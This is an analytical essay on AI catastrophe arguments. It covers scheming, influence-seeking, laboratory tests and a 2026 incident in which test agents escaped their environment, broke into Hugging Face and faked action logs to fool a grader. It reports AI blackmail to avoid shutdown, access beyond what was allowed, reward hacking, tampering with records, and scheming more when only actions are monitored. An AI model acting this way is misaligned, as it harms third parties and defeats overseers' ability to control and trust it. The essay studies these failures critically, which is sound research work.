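C is the capacity of human institutions to challenge and change what AI recommends, and D is the share of decisions they delegate to it. U is 1 in a year when the capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets the annual rates of decline, δ and α, at 0.08 and 0.09, based on research about outsourcing, privatization and fading skills. With full delegation and no use, capacity shrinks by 17 percent a year, and about 3.5 percent remains after 18 years. In Sahoo's simulations, the point of no return comes after roughly 18 years, or 25 if governments adopt common remedies such as formal ways to contest AI decisions.

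When Sahoo varies the two rates, the point of no return ranges from 8 to 50 years but never disappears. Sahoo takes this as evidence that its existence does not depend on the chosen numbers. The result still depends on the equation, in which nothing can make capacity (C) rise. Capacity stays level if institutions delegate nothing and use what they have, and otherwise it falls.

Real institutions can also hire and train people. Suppose they lost 17 percent of their remaining capacity each year but rebuilt 5 percent of their total shortfall. Capacity would then settle at about 23 percent of its original level (0.05/0.22). Sahoo argues that rebuilding would lose funding to crisis spending and AI, which may be true, but this is an assumption built into the model.

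The historical evidence is also thin. Sahoo finds that US federal spending on prevention, adjusted for inflation, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and did not recover when the economy did. The same analysis puts prevention at about 86 percent of all federal spending in 2007, which cannot be right, since the government spent well over $2 trillion that year. Even if the dollar figures are sound, they show that governments can neglect prevention for a long time, not that they are unable to reverse course, since Congress could restore the money in its next budget.

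## The view that misaligned AI agents are a new kind of danger

Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Other researchers worry more about misaligned AI agents, which pursue goals that nobody intended and may hide this while people can still switch them off. These researchers accept that companies cut corners and that officials avoid responsibility. In their view, such failures explain why someone would release a dangerous system, but the danger comes from the system itself.

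### How training could produce a scheming model

Developers train a model by reinforcing whatever scores well, rather than by writing motives into it. The score depends on what the model did, not why, so a model that tells the truth because it cares about honesty can get the same score as one that does so because lies lose points.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares build much of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on this gap. They compare training with evolution, which favored ancestors who sought out energy-rich food but produced people who enjoy sweeteners with almost no energy. They expect a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods to want similarly unplanned things, and to kill everyone in the course of getting them. The comparison shows that a selection process can miss its target, but it is a weaker guide to how badly training will miss, because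 developers can inspect the result, change the training and start again. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers can't do this after a fatal failure.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives a more cautious and detailed version of the argument. Carlsmith uses "scheming" for a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Other deception might involve no such plan, as when a model flatters people just to get a good rating. A schemer would be harder to detect because it would behave well on the tests meant to reveal its motives.

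Carlsmith lists three things a model needs before it can scheme:

1. **Situational awareness.** It understands that it is a model in training and knows what the training rewards.
2. **Long-term goals.** It cares about what happens after the "episode," the stretch of time over which training pushes it to do well.
3. **A reason to play along.** It believes that scoring well now will bring more power later, and that this power will serve its goals.

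He is concerned mainly because a wide range of goals could satisfy the third condition. A model whose ultimate goal was to make paperclips, prove theorems or preserve itself would have the same reason to score well in the meantime. A much narrower range of goals would lead a model to value good behavior for its own sake. Training might therefore produce a long-term goal by accident and then reward the good behavior that this goal motivates. Or, once a model understood its situation, giving it such a goal might be the easiest way for training to raise its score.

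We can't infer how often training finds a goal that would motivate scheming from the number of such goals, and Carlsmith gives several reasons why it might not find one. Training changes a model in small steps that each have to improve its score, and such steps may not be able to turn an honest model into a schemer. Before a model understands its situation, training also penalizes any long-term goal that lowers its score. A schemer has to devote some of its thinking to plans that don't help with the current task, which could hurt its performance. The plan might also fail, since training keeps adjusting the model and may change the goals it is trying to protect.

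Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25 percent, an estimate he describes as "just pulling a number from my gut." It applies to a model that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation, and has gone through standard training on long real-world tasks. For scheming to cause a catastrophe, the model would also have to get an opportunity and succeed. He thinks training on shorter tasks, or deliberately trying to provoke bad behavior before a model understands its situation, could be fairly simple ways to lower the risk.

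### Why influence-seeking would be hard to remove

Christiano had described a similar danger for society as a whole in the second half of *What failure looks like*. He started from things that tend to expand their own influence, such as corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. They come to dominate the systems they are part of unless competition or deliberate effort holds them back. AI training tries out enormous numbers of ways of behaving, and one that seeks influence would also score well, because scoring well is a way to gain influence. He didn't know how often training would produce such behavior, but found it very plausible that it would do so by default.

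He worries more about how people will respond. If they give more responsibility to systems that seem well-meaning, seeming well-meaning becomes the best way for a system to gain influence. Society's defenses work only while the people running them understand more than the systems they are checking. Once people have to rely on AI for that checking too, the AI doing it might also only seem well-meaning.

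In Christiano's story, influence-seeking systems spend the early years making money for their owners and giving sensible advice. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. People may get so good at catching small failures that they never see a medium-sized one, which might have persuaded them to fund a real solution. Then a war or a serious cyberattack sets off failures in many automated systems at once, when society can no longer recover. At that point the systems have more to gain from keeping influence than from continuing to behave well.

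The end could also come quietly, with a military leader issuing an order that has no effect. Carl Shulman objected in the discussion that this description hides how violent the outcome could be, since the armies would by then be robotic. Christiano agreed that robot armies were an important part of this half of the story, but he expected people to lose control before AI could win an open war against a united humanity.

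The immediate damage might look like the damage from any other breakdown in a complicated system. Christiano says the key difference from an ordinary accident is that capable, influence-seeking systems would remain afterwards, and people probably could not get rid of them.

### What bureaucracies, fraudsters and spies have lacked

Parts of this scenario have already happened in human institutions. In the 1940s, Kim Philby ran British intelligence's anti-Soviet section while secretly working for the Soviet Union, so a disloyal agent has already taken over the defense against disloyal agents. Fraudsters behave honestly until the sum is large enough to be worth stealing, and government departments have protected their budgets from successive reforming ministers.

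But the Soviets had to recruit Philby and each of his fellow spies separately, and any of them could have confessed. Members of a bureaucracy also differ from each other, so someone usually objects, leaks or refuses to go along. A company, by contrast, can run millions of copies of one model and use some to check the work of others. If one copy has a hidden aim, the rest probably have it too, without any recruitment or secret meetings.

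Training a model also differs from hiring a person because the tests used in training help shape the model. An employer may hire a fraudster by mistake, but the job interview doesn't make him dishonest. When developers penalize bad behavior they detect, they might teach the model to behave well or only to avoid detection. Carlsmith is most worried about models that, while still under human control, undermine the work of aligning and securing later models. Philby had no comparable power to change how the next generation of officers thought, though he could mislead his colleagues.

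A misaligned AI could have a hidden aim that its own tests helped to form, many identical copies, and more ability than the people checking it. No bureaucracy, fraudster or spy has had all three, though whether any AI has is a separate question. Copying also helps the defenders, because investigators can observe the same model in the same situation a thousand times, which they could not do with a human spy like Philby. Carlsmith suggests making real chances to escape hard to distinguish from traps, which would give a scheming AI a reason to keep behaving well.

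### Evidence from laboratory tests

#### Blackmail and assigned goals

The best-known evidence comes from *Agentic Misalignment*, a study Anthropic released in 2025. It placed models from several companies in fictional workplaces where their goals conflicted with their employer's or someone planned to replace them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Others committed corporate espionage. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) adds that models sometimes acknowledged an ethical rule and then broke it.

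Anthropic designed the blackmail test partly to make an impression. A member of its alignment team said policymakers needed results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison 2026). That is a fair reason to run a demonstration, but it makes the test a poor guide to how often an agent would resort to blackmail in an ordinary office. The test does show that models could come up with the plan unprompted and that their safety training did not reliably stop them.

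*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tests which features of a situation cause scheming. It uses 400 scenarios, each with a harmless short-term task that an agent could complete honestly. The researchers separately varied whether the agent also had a long-term goal such as self-preservation, whether failure had consequences for it, how much strategic advice it received, and how closely anyone was watching. Another AI model looked for scheming in the agents' reasoning and actions. This monitor's F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) was about 91 percent when checked against human judgments.

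Adding a long-term goal had the largest effect, leading all five tested agents to scheme at high rates. Some scheming occurred even without a goal, pressure or advice. Agents threatened with bad consequences often schemed in their reasoning but never acted on it. Agents based on several commercial models schemed more often when they knew that someone was monitoring their actions but not their reasoning. Partial oversight is common in organizations, so this may be the most worrying result in practice, although the models were already old when the paper appeared in September 2026.

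Ruan and colleagues chose their scenarios in a way that inflates the rates. They first gave agents a long-term goal and a light hint, then kept only scenarios in which at least one agent schemed. Some of those agents would have schemed by chance, so removing the goal and the hint should lower the rate somewhat even if neither had any effect. When a goal sharply changes the rates of all five models, this selection probably doesn't explain the whole change, but the exact size of the goal's effect is uncertain. Human reviewers also rated 40 of the scenarios only 2.7 out of 4 on whether the agent could complete the task with the tools provided, and this problem may have raised the rates further.

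The result supports only part of Carlsmith's argument. It suggests that a model with a long-term goal will often hide what it is doing to pursue that goal. But the researchers supplied the goal, so the result doesn't show whether ordinary training would create one, which is Carlsmith's hardest question.

#### From cheating to wider misalignment

Experiments on reward hacking address that question more directly, because the unwanted behavior in them arises from training. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned, though nobody had trained them to do these things. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) independently reproduced the effect with a public model, Llama 3.3 70B.

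Jose and Stastny trained the model on 103 programming problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong, so a correct program would fail. The model could pass by stopping the program before the tests ran or by returning the expected answers without solving the problem, and the instructions described both tricks. In the runs where it learned to cheat, it cheated almost every time by the end of training. They then gave it tests unrelated to programming. In one, a trading assistant could gain influence by framing a colleague for a regulatory violation. They averaged ten measures of misalignment into a score, which was between 0.25 and 0.36 in the five runs with cheating and lower for models that never learned to cheat.

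The effect almost disappeared when Jose and Stastny told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment score stayed close to that of models that never had. This technique, called inoculation prompting, seems to work because cheating with permission no longer implies anything about the model's character.

Jose and Stastny also tested whether they could inoculate a model in advance. They first trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model's behavior matched the documents on every measure they tried. It defended reward hacking in debates and rated its own cheating favorably. After the same training on faulty tests, however, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, and every run scored higher than every run in the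 earlier group. A difference that clear would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

This matters for anyone who hopes to check a model's values by asking about them, because the model gave the answers its developers wanted, and those answers did not predict how later training would change it. Jose and Stastny tested only one model in one setting, and their documents contained very little text compared with the model's original training data. The documents had also made the model somewhat more misaligned on one test before it learned to cheat.

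Jose and Stastny note that another replication found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. When researchers trained two other open models, GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, on a more varied set of coding tasks, both cheated frequently but showed essentially no wider misalignment, even when the instructions called cheating a sign of a broken and dangerous model. One possible explanation is that a model that learns many tricks learns them only as techniques, while a model that learns one or two learns to identify as a cheater. Reward hacking can therefore cause wider misalignment, but not reliably, and researchers do not yet understand the details it depends on.

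#### Newer failures

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes other kinds of misconduct by more recent models. Leading models working as autonomous agents sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabeled data and coached whistleblowers. Not all of these cases are evidence of power-seeking. An agent that assists fraud is helping a dishonest person, and one that coaches a whistleblower may be acting on moral principles that its employer never asked it to apply.

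None of these experiments found a model that had acquired a long-term goal in ordinary training and hidden it to gain power. This is some evidence against scheming in the models tested, since a clumsy schemer would probably have made mistakes. It is much weaker evidence against competent scheming, because a competent schemer would have passed the tests.

### The reply that disloyal agents are an old problem

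People have always had to rely on agents whose interests differ from their own. Owners hire managers, patients trust surgeons, and kings needed generals who could have overthrown them. Economists study this as the principal-agent problem, in which a principal delegates work to an agent but cannot see everything the agent knows and does. The law has its own rules for such relationships. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) applies both traditions to AI agents and regards them as robust frameworks for many of the problems these agents raise.

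A small example shows how economists measure the cost. Suppose a job costs the agent $10 worth of effort. If the agent works, the job succeeds 80 percent of the time, and if the agent shirks, it succeeds 30 percent of the time. The employer sees only whether the job succeeded and can pay a bonus w for success, but can't impose a fine for failure. The agent will work if

0.8w − 10 ≥ 0.3w,

which means that w must be at least $20. The agent's expected pay is then $16 for $10 of effort. The extra $6 is called an agency rent, and it exists only because the employer cannot observe the effort directly. If luck mattered more and a shirking agent succeeded 60 percent of the time, the bonus would have to be $50 and the rent would rise to $30.

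This calculation doesn't depend on how clever the agent is, because the model already assumes that the agent always makes the best choice for itself. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a 2019 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson used this point against Christiano. He argued that economists usually assume perfectly rational agents, who are in effect infinitely smart, and still find only modest rents. Economists have identified many things that make delegation harder, such as hidden actions, noisy results and agents who can easily coordinate with each other, but they have not found that smarter agents make it harder, all else being equal.

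Hanson expects agents' rents to grow roughly in line with the value of their work. If AI makes an activity twice as valuable, the agents might take twice as much, but the principal would also be about twice as well off. He asks readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. It is far from obvious that the child would do better with less capable advisers. He thinks anyone who considers AI a radical exception should have to show why.

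Edward V became king of England in 1483, aged twelve. His uncle Richard, an experienced administrator and soldier, became his protector, took the crown within three months and confined the boy in the Tower of London, where he disappeared. One case does not refute a claim about averages, and many other child monarchs grew up safely under able regents. But a good average is little reassurance if a single disloyal agent can take everything. Richard lasted only two years as king because a rival could still raise an army against him.

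Standard models of delegation leave out what Richard did. In the example above, the agent can work or shirk, and the employer knows both options. Suppose the agent has a third option the employer has never thought of, such as quietly selling the business for $1,000. The agent would take it despite a bonus of $20 or $50. An economist could add this option to the model, but the disaster would then follow directly from the new assumption. We cannot learn from the calculation whether a real AI agent will have such an option or whether its developers will foresee it.

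Most models also assume that courts will enforce the contract, and very few consider a principal who reasons less well than the agent. The size of the rent may not matter either, since Christiano does not think his story requires AI systems to take unusually large rents. They could earn ordinary ones, accumulate influence, and use it against people later. The rents would not include that later harm, just as an economist would count a bodyguard's wages as a cost of hiring him, but not the harm done if he saved those wages, bought a gun and shot his employer.

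The economic literature mostly studies a different situation, so it supports Hanson's reassurance less strongly than he suggests, and it doesn't support Christiano either. Hanson is right that intelligence alone does not make an agent disloyal, and some of the factors he lists apply directly to AI. Copies of one model might coordinate easily, which would make delegation harder. But companies can run a competing model almost immediately if the first one costs too much, which is much faster than training a rival surgeon.

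Sornette and colleagues connect AI misconduct to human history in another way, arguing that models learn from a written record full of ultimatums, unequal treaties and debt traps. They see blackmail as an extreme form of the same kind of bargaining, so a model that resorts to it when threatened is reproducing what people have often done when they had leverage and few alternatives. For them, the main danger is that AI will make familiar human strategies faster and more widespread, and they doubt that training can remove them completely.

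This is a plausible account of where the models learned to resist correction, and it fits the finding that pressure and conflicting goals make them more likely to resist. But it would not make the agents any easier to correct. Human history also contains mutinies and coups, and an AI that had learned about resistance entirely from people would still fail the fourth question, whether a system is free of an agent that resists correction.

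### Steady pursuit of a wrong goal, or a hot mess?

The argument for scheming assumes that future AI will pursue its goals consistently. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar assumption by examining whether models fail in the same way each time, as an agent with a wrong goal would, or in different ways that serve no goal.

They ran each model many times on the same task and split its error into two parts:

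Error = Bias² + Variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from each other. Suppose a company tells its purchasing agents to order 100 boxes. One agent orders 120 every time, so its average squared error is 400, all from bias. Another orders 80 half the time and 120 the other half. Its average order is right, and its average squared error is also 400, all from variance. Only the first agent's errors suggest a consistent goal, which is to order more boxes than it should.

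Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as the share of total error that comes from variance, added up over all the questions in a test:

Error-incoherence = ΣVariance / ΣError.

A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a value of 1 means its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on difficult science questions, general knowledge, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Because hard questions take longer, they also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of these attempts were clearly more incoherent than the shorter half, but about equally accurate.

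Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisier. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

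Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI may sometimes cause industrial accidents through unpredictable misbehavior, but is less likely to consistently pursue a misaligned goal. If they are right, Perrow's work and research on high-reliability organizations would be better guides to AI risk than Carlsmith's work. There are several reasons to be careful about that conclusion.

Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model becomes both less biased and less random. If bias² falls from 300 to 20 and variance from 100 to 30, incoherence rises from 25 to 60 percent. Long reasoning may also be a symptom of confusion rather than its cause. Incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4 when the models had a larger reasoning budget.

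The measure also compares separate attempts, so it cannot show whether the model had a steady aim within any one of them. If an agent commits blackmail in 5 of 100 runs and each blackmail counts as an error of 1, the total error is 0.05, the squared bias is 0.05² = 0.0025, and the variance is the remaining 0.0475. Incoherence is then 95 percent, even if the agent carefully planned all five blackmails. For any all-or-nothing failure with probability p, incoherence is 1 − p, so rare failures always look incoherent. A high score therefore cannot rule out an agent that occasionally settles on a harmful plan and carries it out. The rarity of failures does not explain the finding about long reasoning, however, because models made more errors on the questions that took longest.

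A more basic limitation is that nearly all the tasks had a known right answer, and the researchers believe training had aimed the models at roughly the right target. They warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could become the main source of error as models improve and their other errors shrink. They conclude that research on reward hacking, which is this kind of mistake, becomes more important. A scheming model would also do well on such tests, so it would add no bias or variance until it stopped cooperating.

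Readers of *What failure looks like* had argued about the same idea years earlier. One suggested that noise would keep language models from sticking to a bad plan forever. Another replied that a model too noisy to follow a bad long-term plan would be too noisy to follow any long-term plan, so it would be safe only because it was weak. Companies are paying to remove this protection because they want agents that can finish a month's work without losing track of the task.

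Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to the same question and found that variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, while bias didn't change. An organization could remove many random mistakes in a similar way by having several copies of a model check each other. But if the copies share a wrong goal, they will agree with each other, and the people in charge may take that agreement as confirmation.

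## Were the 2026 AI agent break-ins failures of companies or of models?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to, and nearly all were copies of a single research model. People cite the incident both to blame AI companies and to blame the models. It is the best test so far of whether companies or models are the cause, because OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents and outside researchers could later read what the agents wrote at the time.

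### Nine weeks of warning signs

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text called a flag. OpenAI wanted each agent to work alone and without internet access. It had switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers to measure the models' full capabilities.

Agents had already begun to communicate during training in May, when one of them left a note on a shared internal service asking others for a missing file. More notes followed, and the service became an improvised message board. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives this sequence:

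| Date (2026) | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | Did not shut anything down |
| June 27 | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' access and rebuilt it |
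| July 7 | | Resumed the hacking tests |
| July 10–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories | Did not notice |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| July 19–20 | Another alert led to agents that had taken control of an OpenAI research cluster | Stopped the tests and confirmed the link to Hugging Face |
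| July 23–29 | | Shut down the research models, finding one more active copy on July 29 |

By July 5, two groups inside OpenAI had come across the message board. One team saw it in May, and responders traced the June alert to it. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the board or what it meant. They fixed the weakness they knew about and restarted the tests. NASA's top managers had also been unaware of Mulloy's waivers.

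The early warnings were probably harder to interpret at the time than they seem when listed together. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to look for software weaknesses, so an alert that they were doing so had an innocent explanation. The decision to resume on July 7 is harder to excuse, because responders had already found that agents had taken over a service OpenAI relied on.

Some of the activity had also reached Hugging Face as early as May, when agents hijacked user accounts and probed the site for weaknesses, according to researchers cited in CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026).

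People inside OpenAI had raised concerns too. The New York Times reported on September 29 that two employees had emailed top executives months before the break-in, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time, and the employees said no extra security followed. The employees spoke anonymously, but the newspaper saw the messages. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of the story.

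Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that OpenAI also fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. NPR published the researchers' first interview since their dismissal on October 23. A dismissal after a complaint doesn't prove retaliation, but colleagues who see it may well hesitate to raise alarms themselves.

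This history contains three of the four mechanisms that Barkett and colleagues look for in AI companies. There was production pressure, important information stayed with the people who found it, and OpenAI trusted a test environment because it had already validated that environment. Production pressure fits less well than the other two. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so no launch date depended on it directly.

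### What the agents were trying to do

The agents' own reasoning makes it harder to explain the break-ins as an ordinary organizational failure with unusual software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts over six days at OpenAI. Two of the three researchers work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

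They found that OpenAI's instructions were clear. Each agent could use only one specified weakness in the target software, and the instructions said that any other approach would fail. But ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way.

At OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other ((0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700)). An agent with a task it could not solve and days of computing time kept looking for another way to pass.

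The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected an automated grader to check how they had found each flag. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about that grader. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check the method, so an agent could have received full marks by submitting the flag it already had.

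Over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents realized the attack was out of scope and unethical, but thought it would help with cheating and were inclined to help their peers. Some refused, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Another agent hesitated over the same concern until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated the post as authorization, although no person had given any.

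The agents had in effect formed an organization, with coordinators, specialists and rules for settling conflicts. One agent issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Recruiters persuaded agents that were running out of computing budget to risk their own tasks for the benefit of the rest. In Darley and Latané's experiment, the presence of other people discouraged each person from acting, but here the presence of other agents led agents to join in something that many of them had recognized as wrong.

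At least 20 percent of the agents in the transcripts showed clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained small faked entries. In every case Wijk and colleagues saw, the purpose was to fool the automated grader, not a person. When Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13, the ones whose reasoning the researchers quote noticed the loss of access and either waited or told the others.

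The fourth question is about an agent that resists correction. The agents in these records cheated and hid it from a grader, but there is little sign that they resisted the people in charge. There is also no clear case of scheming, since the agents were mostly trying to pass the test. But the evidence ends on July 13, before agents took control of OpenAI's own research cluster.

The investigation's agreed scope also excluded how the behavior arose in training and how well OpenAI responded. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyze most of it. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) call the details of the incident scary and the limits of the investigation terrifying.

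### Training that rewarded the wrong methods

OpenAI did look at training and found that, during a run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly went outside the bounds of their tasks, and training sometimes rewarded them for it. This is probably the most important evidence about the cause.

In one task, OpenAI told an agent to give a social media post a particular time stamp, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent took control of the underlying system, changed the time and received a positive reward. Another agent, told to re-create software without seeing the original, obtained the original, copied it and was also rewarded. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed fairly flat during training, but serious forms rose sharply. OpenAI thinks agents learned this from legitimate exercises in which they cooperated through an approved tool.

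People who blame the company can compare the break-ins to the English health targets, because OpenAI rewarded results without reliably checking methods and set some tasks that nobody could complete honestly. Those who blame the model can point to the process that Christiano and Carlsmith described, in which training reinforces whatever scores well and the resulting tendency later appears where nobody wants it.

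The break-ins were failures of both the companies and the models. The agents did things their instructions prohibited. They probably learned to go around obstacles from rewards that OpenAI can identify, rather than developing an unexplained urge to attack other companies.

This cause is only probable because OpenAI reviewed training records and did not run an experiment to isolate it. METR has proposed a stronger test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Researchers would remove specific parts of a model's training data and see whether its behavior changed. If a model trained without the faulty tasks still broke out of its environment, fixing those tasks would not be enough.

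### The dispute over "rogue" agents

Nguyen and colleagues object to calling the agents "rogue," "autonomous" or "misaligned." They argue that a model's outputs result from human decisions, and that investigators who begin by asking why the model misbehaved may help build the company's defense. Their Princeton report instead uses the term "AI model hazards" for conventional failures of technical and operational safeguards for which a company can be held accountable.

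Their chronology counts 64 days from the first sighting of the message board to the last shutdown. Under the June 27 alert, it misleadingly describes roughly 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages. Wijk and colleagues counted those on a new board that agents created on July 8, after OpenAI had wiped the old one, so the figures don't show what staff could see in June. Correcting this weakens the case against the June decision but not the case against resuming in July.

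OpenAI's changing description of the incident gives their worry some support. The company at first understood it mainly as a security issue and later attributed it to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks," according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. The later description can make the incident sound like an unsolved research problem rather than a security failure, which is usually somebody's fault. But it also reflects what OpenAI had since learned, and the company did not use it to deny responsibility, writing that the incident "should never have occurred."

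Nguyen and colleagues are persuasive about accountability, which does not depend on what the agents wanted. But a company can be fully responsible for a break-in and still need to know why its agents did it, and Nguyen and colleagues' approach is less helpful for that. An investigation that ignored the agents' reasoning would have missed that impossible tasks contributed to the break-ins.

The blogger Scott Alexander takes nearly the opposite view in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. He grants that a hacking test naturally suggests hacking, that OpenAI had turned off some guardrails, and that it may have built the test environment badly, but he still considers the incident a textbook case of misalignment. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole world into paperclips, and it too would be doing what it was told. Alexander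 argues that training agents to succeed at tasks gives them goals based on success, which they may pursue in ways nobody intended.

He wrote before the detailed reports came out and assumed that OpenAI had not told the agents to avoid attacking other companies. The actual instructions were stricter, which strengthens his argument. The agents also already had the answers he thought they were after. They wanted to fool the grader, which fits even better with an agent that cares about its score.

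Alexander classes the incident as AI misbehavior. He distinguishes this, following Samuel Hammond, from a truly rogue AI, which has left its servers and is acting to evade control. The agents can therefore fairly be called misaligned, if that means only that they pursued an end their developer did not intend. But calling them rogue suggests an independence they did not have, since the attack shrank when a large share of them stopped running on July 12.

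Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, look for a middle ground between two camps. They say security specialists mostly blame OpenAI for neglecting basic precautions, while AI safety researchers mostly see a failure of alignment that will get worse as agents learn to reason covertly. They side with the security specialists about the July attack because they think known methods of AI control, which limit and monitor what an agent can do whether or not it is aligned, would have prevented it.

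But they do not think 30-year-old security methods are enough on their own. They expect control to keep up with increasingly capable agents only if companies invest in research, turn existing methods into usable tools and change their organizations so that people use them. They think an additional dollar would do more good on this work than on alignment research, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also reject the idea that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic, and would rather identify specific dangers, such as hacking or biological weapons, and build defenses against each.

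They have changed their minds on some points. They now say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing. This concession is significant because their original reassurance relied on organizations deciding how much power to give a system. OpenAI gave its agents access to only one internal service, and the agents obtained the rest themselves, including access to Hugging Face.

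FAI's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) refers in its title to Perrow's theory of accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems. The system was certainly complex, since a service for installing software became a meeting place for agents, and training in approved teamwork probably encouraged unapproved teamwork. But it was loosely coupled for most of the period, with 45 days between the first sighting of the message board and the start of the break-in. It became tightly coupled only on July 11, when the share of agents on the board that had joined the attack rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent in less than a day. Perrow's theory therefore explains why the attack would have been hard to stop that afternoon, but not why nobody stopped the tests in June.

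### The British test of Claude Mythos 5

Kapoor and Narayanan refer to loss-of-control incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes OpenAI's management a less obvious explanation than it would be if only its agents had behaved this way. Alexander describes an Anthropic test in which Claude Mythos came across an answer key on a badly configured machine. Researchers using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words saw that the model was considering how to cover its tracks.

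A more serious case occurred in July 2026, when the British government's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on hacking tasks with internet access and its cyber safeguards turned off. The agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

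The institute then replayed the scenario with changes, which makes this case more informative in one respect than OpenAI's reconstruction. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when researchers asked the model separately about attacking, it often said an attack would be harmful.

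The model could answer an ethical question correctly and still act against that answer while pursuing a task, so ignorance does not explain the behavior. OpenAI's agents likewise joined an attack they had recognized as improper. Jose and Stastny had found a similar gap between a model's stated views and its behavior.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, which may mean that Anthropic's later training worked. But statements that they were being tested also appeared more often in their output. Suppose an old model attacks in 40 percent of runs and a new one in 20 percent. If the new model detects a test in half its runs and never attacks in those, it still attacks in 40 percent of the rest, as often as the old one. The institute's result could therefore reflect real improvement, better detection of tests, or both.

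### Which single change would have prevented each incident?

Stopping the ExploitGym run on June 27 or pausing longer in July might have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, if staff had used the time to understand the message board. A shorter delay would have achieved little. OpenAI did pause for two days and wipe the board, but agents set up a new one within about a day of restarting. The agent that set up the main July board did not know about an earlier one. By then the model itself tended to create such boards, so deleting one was not enough.

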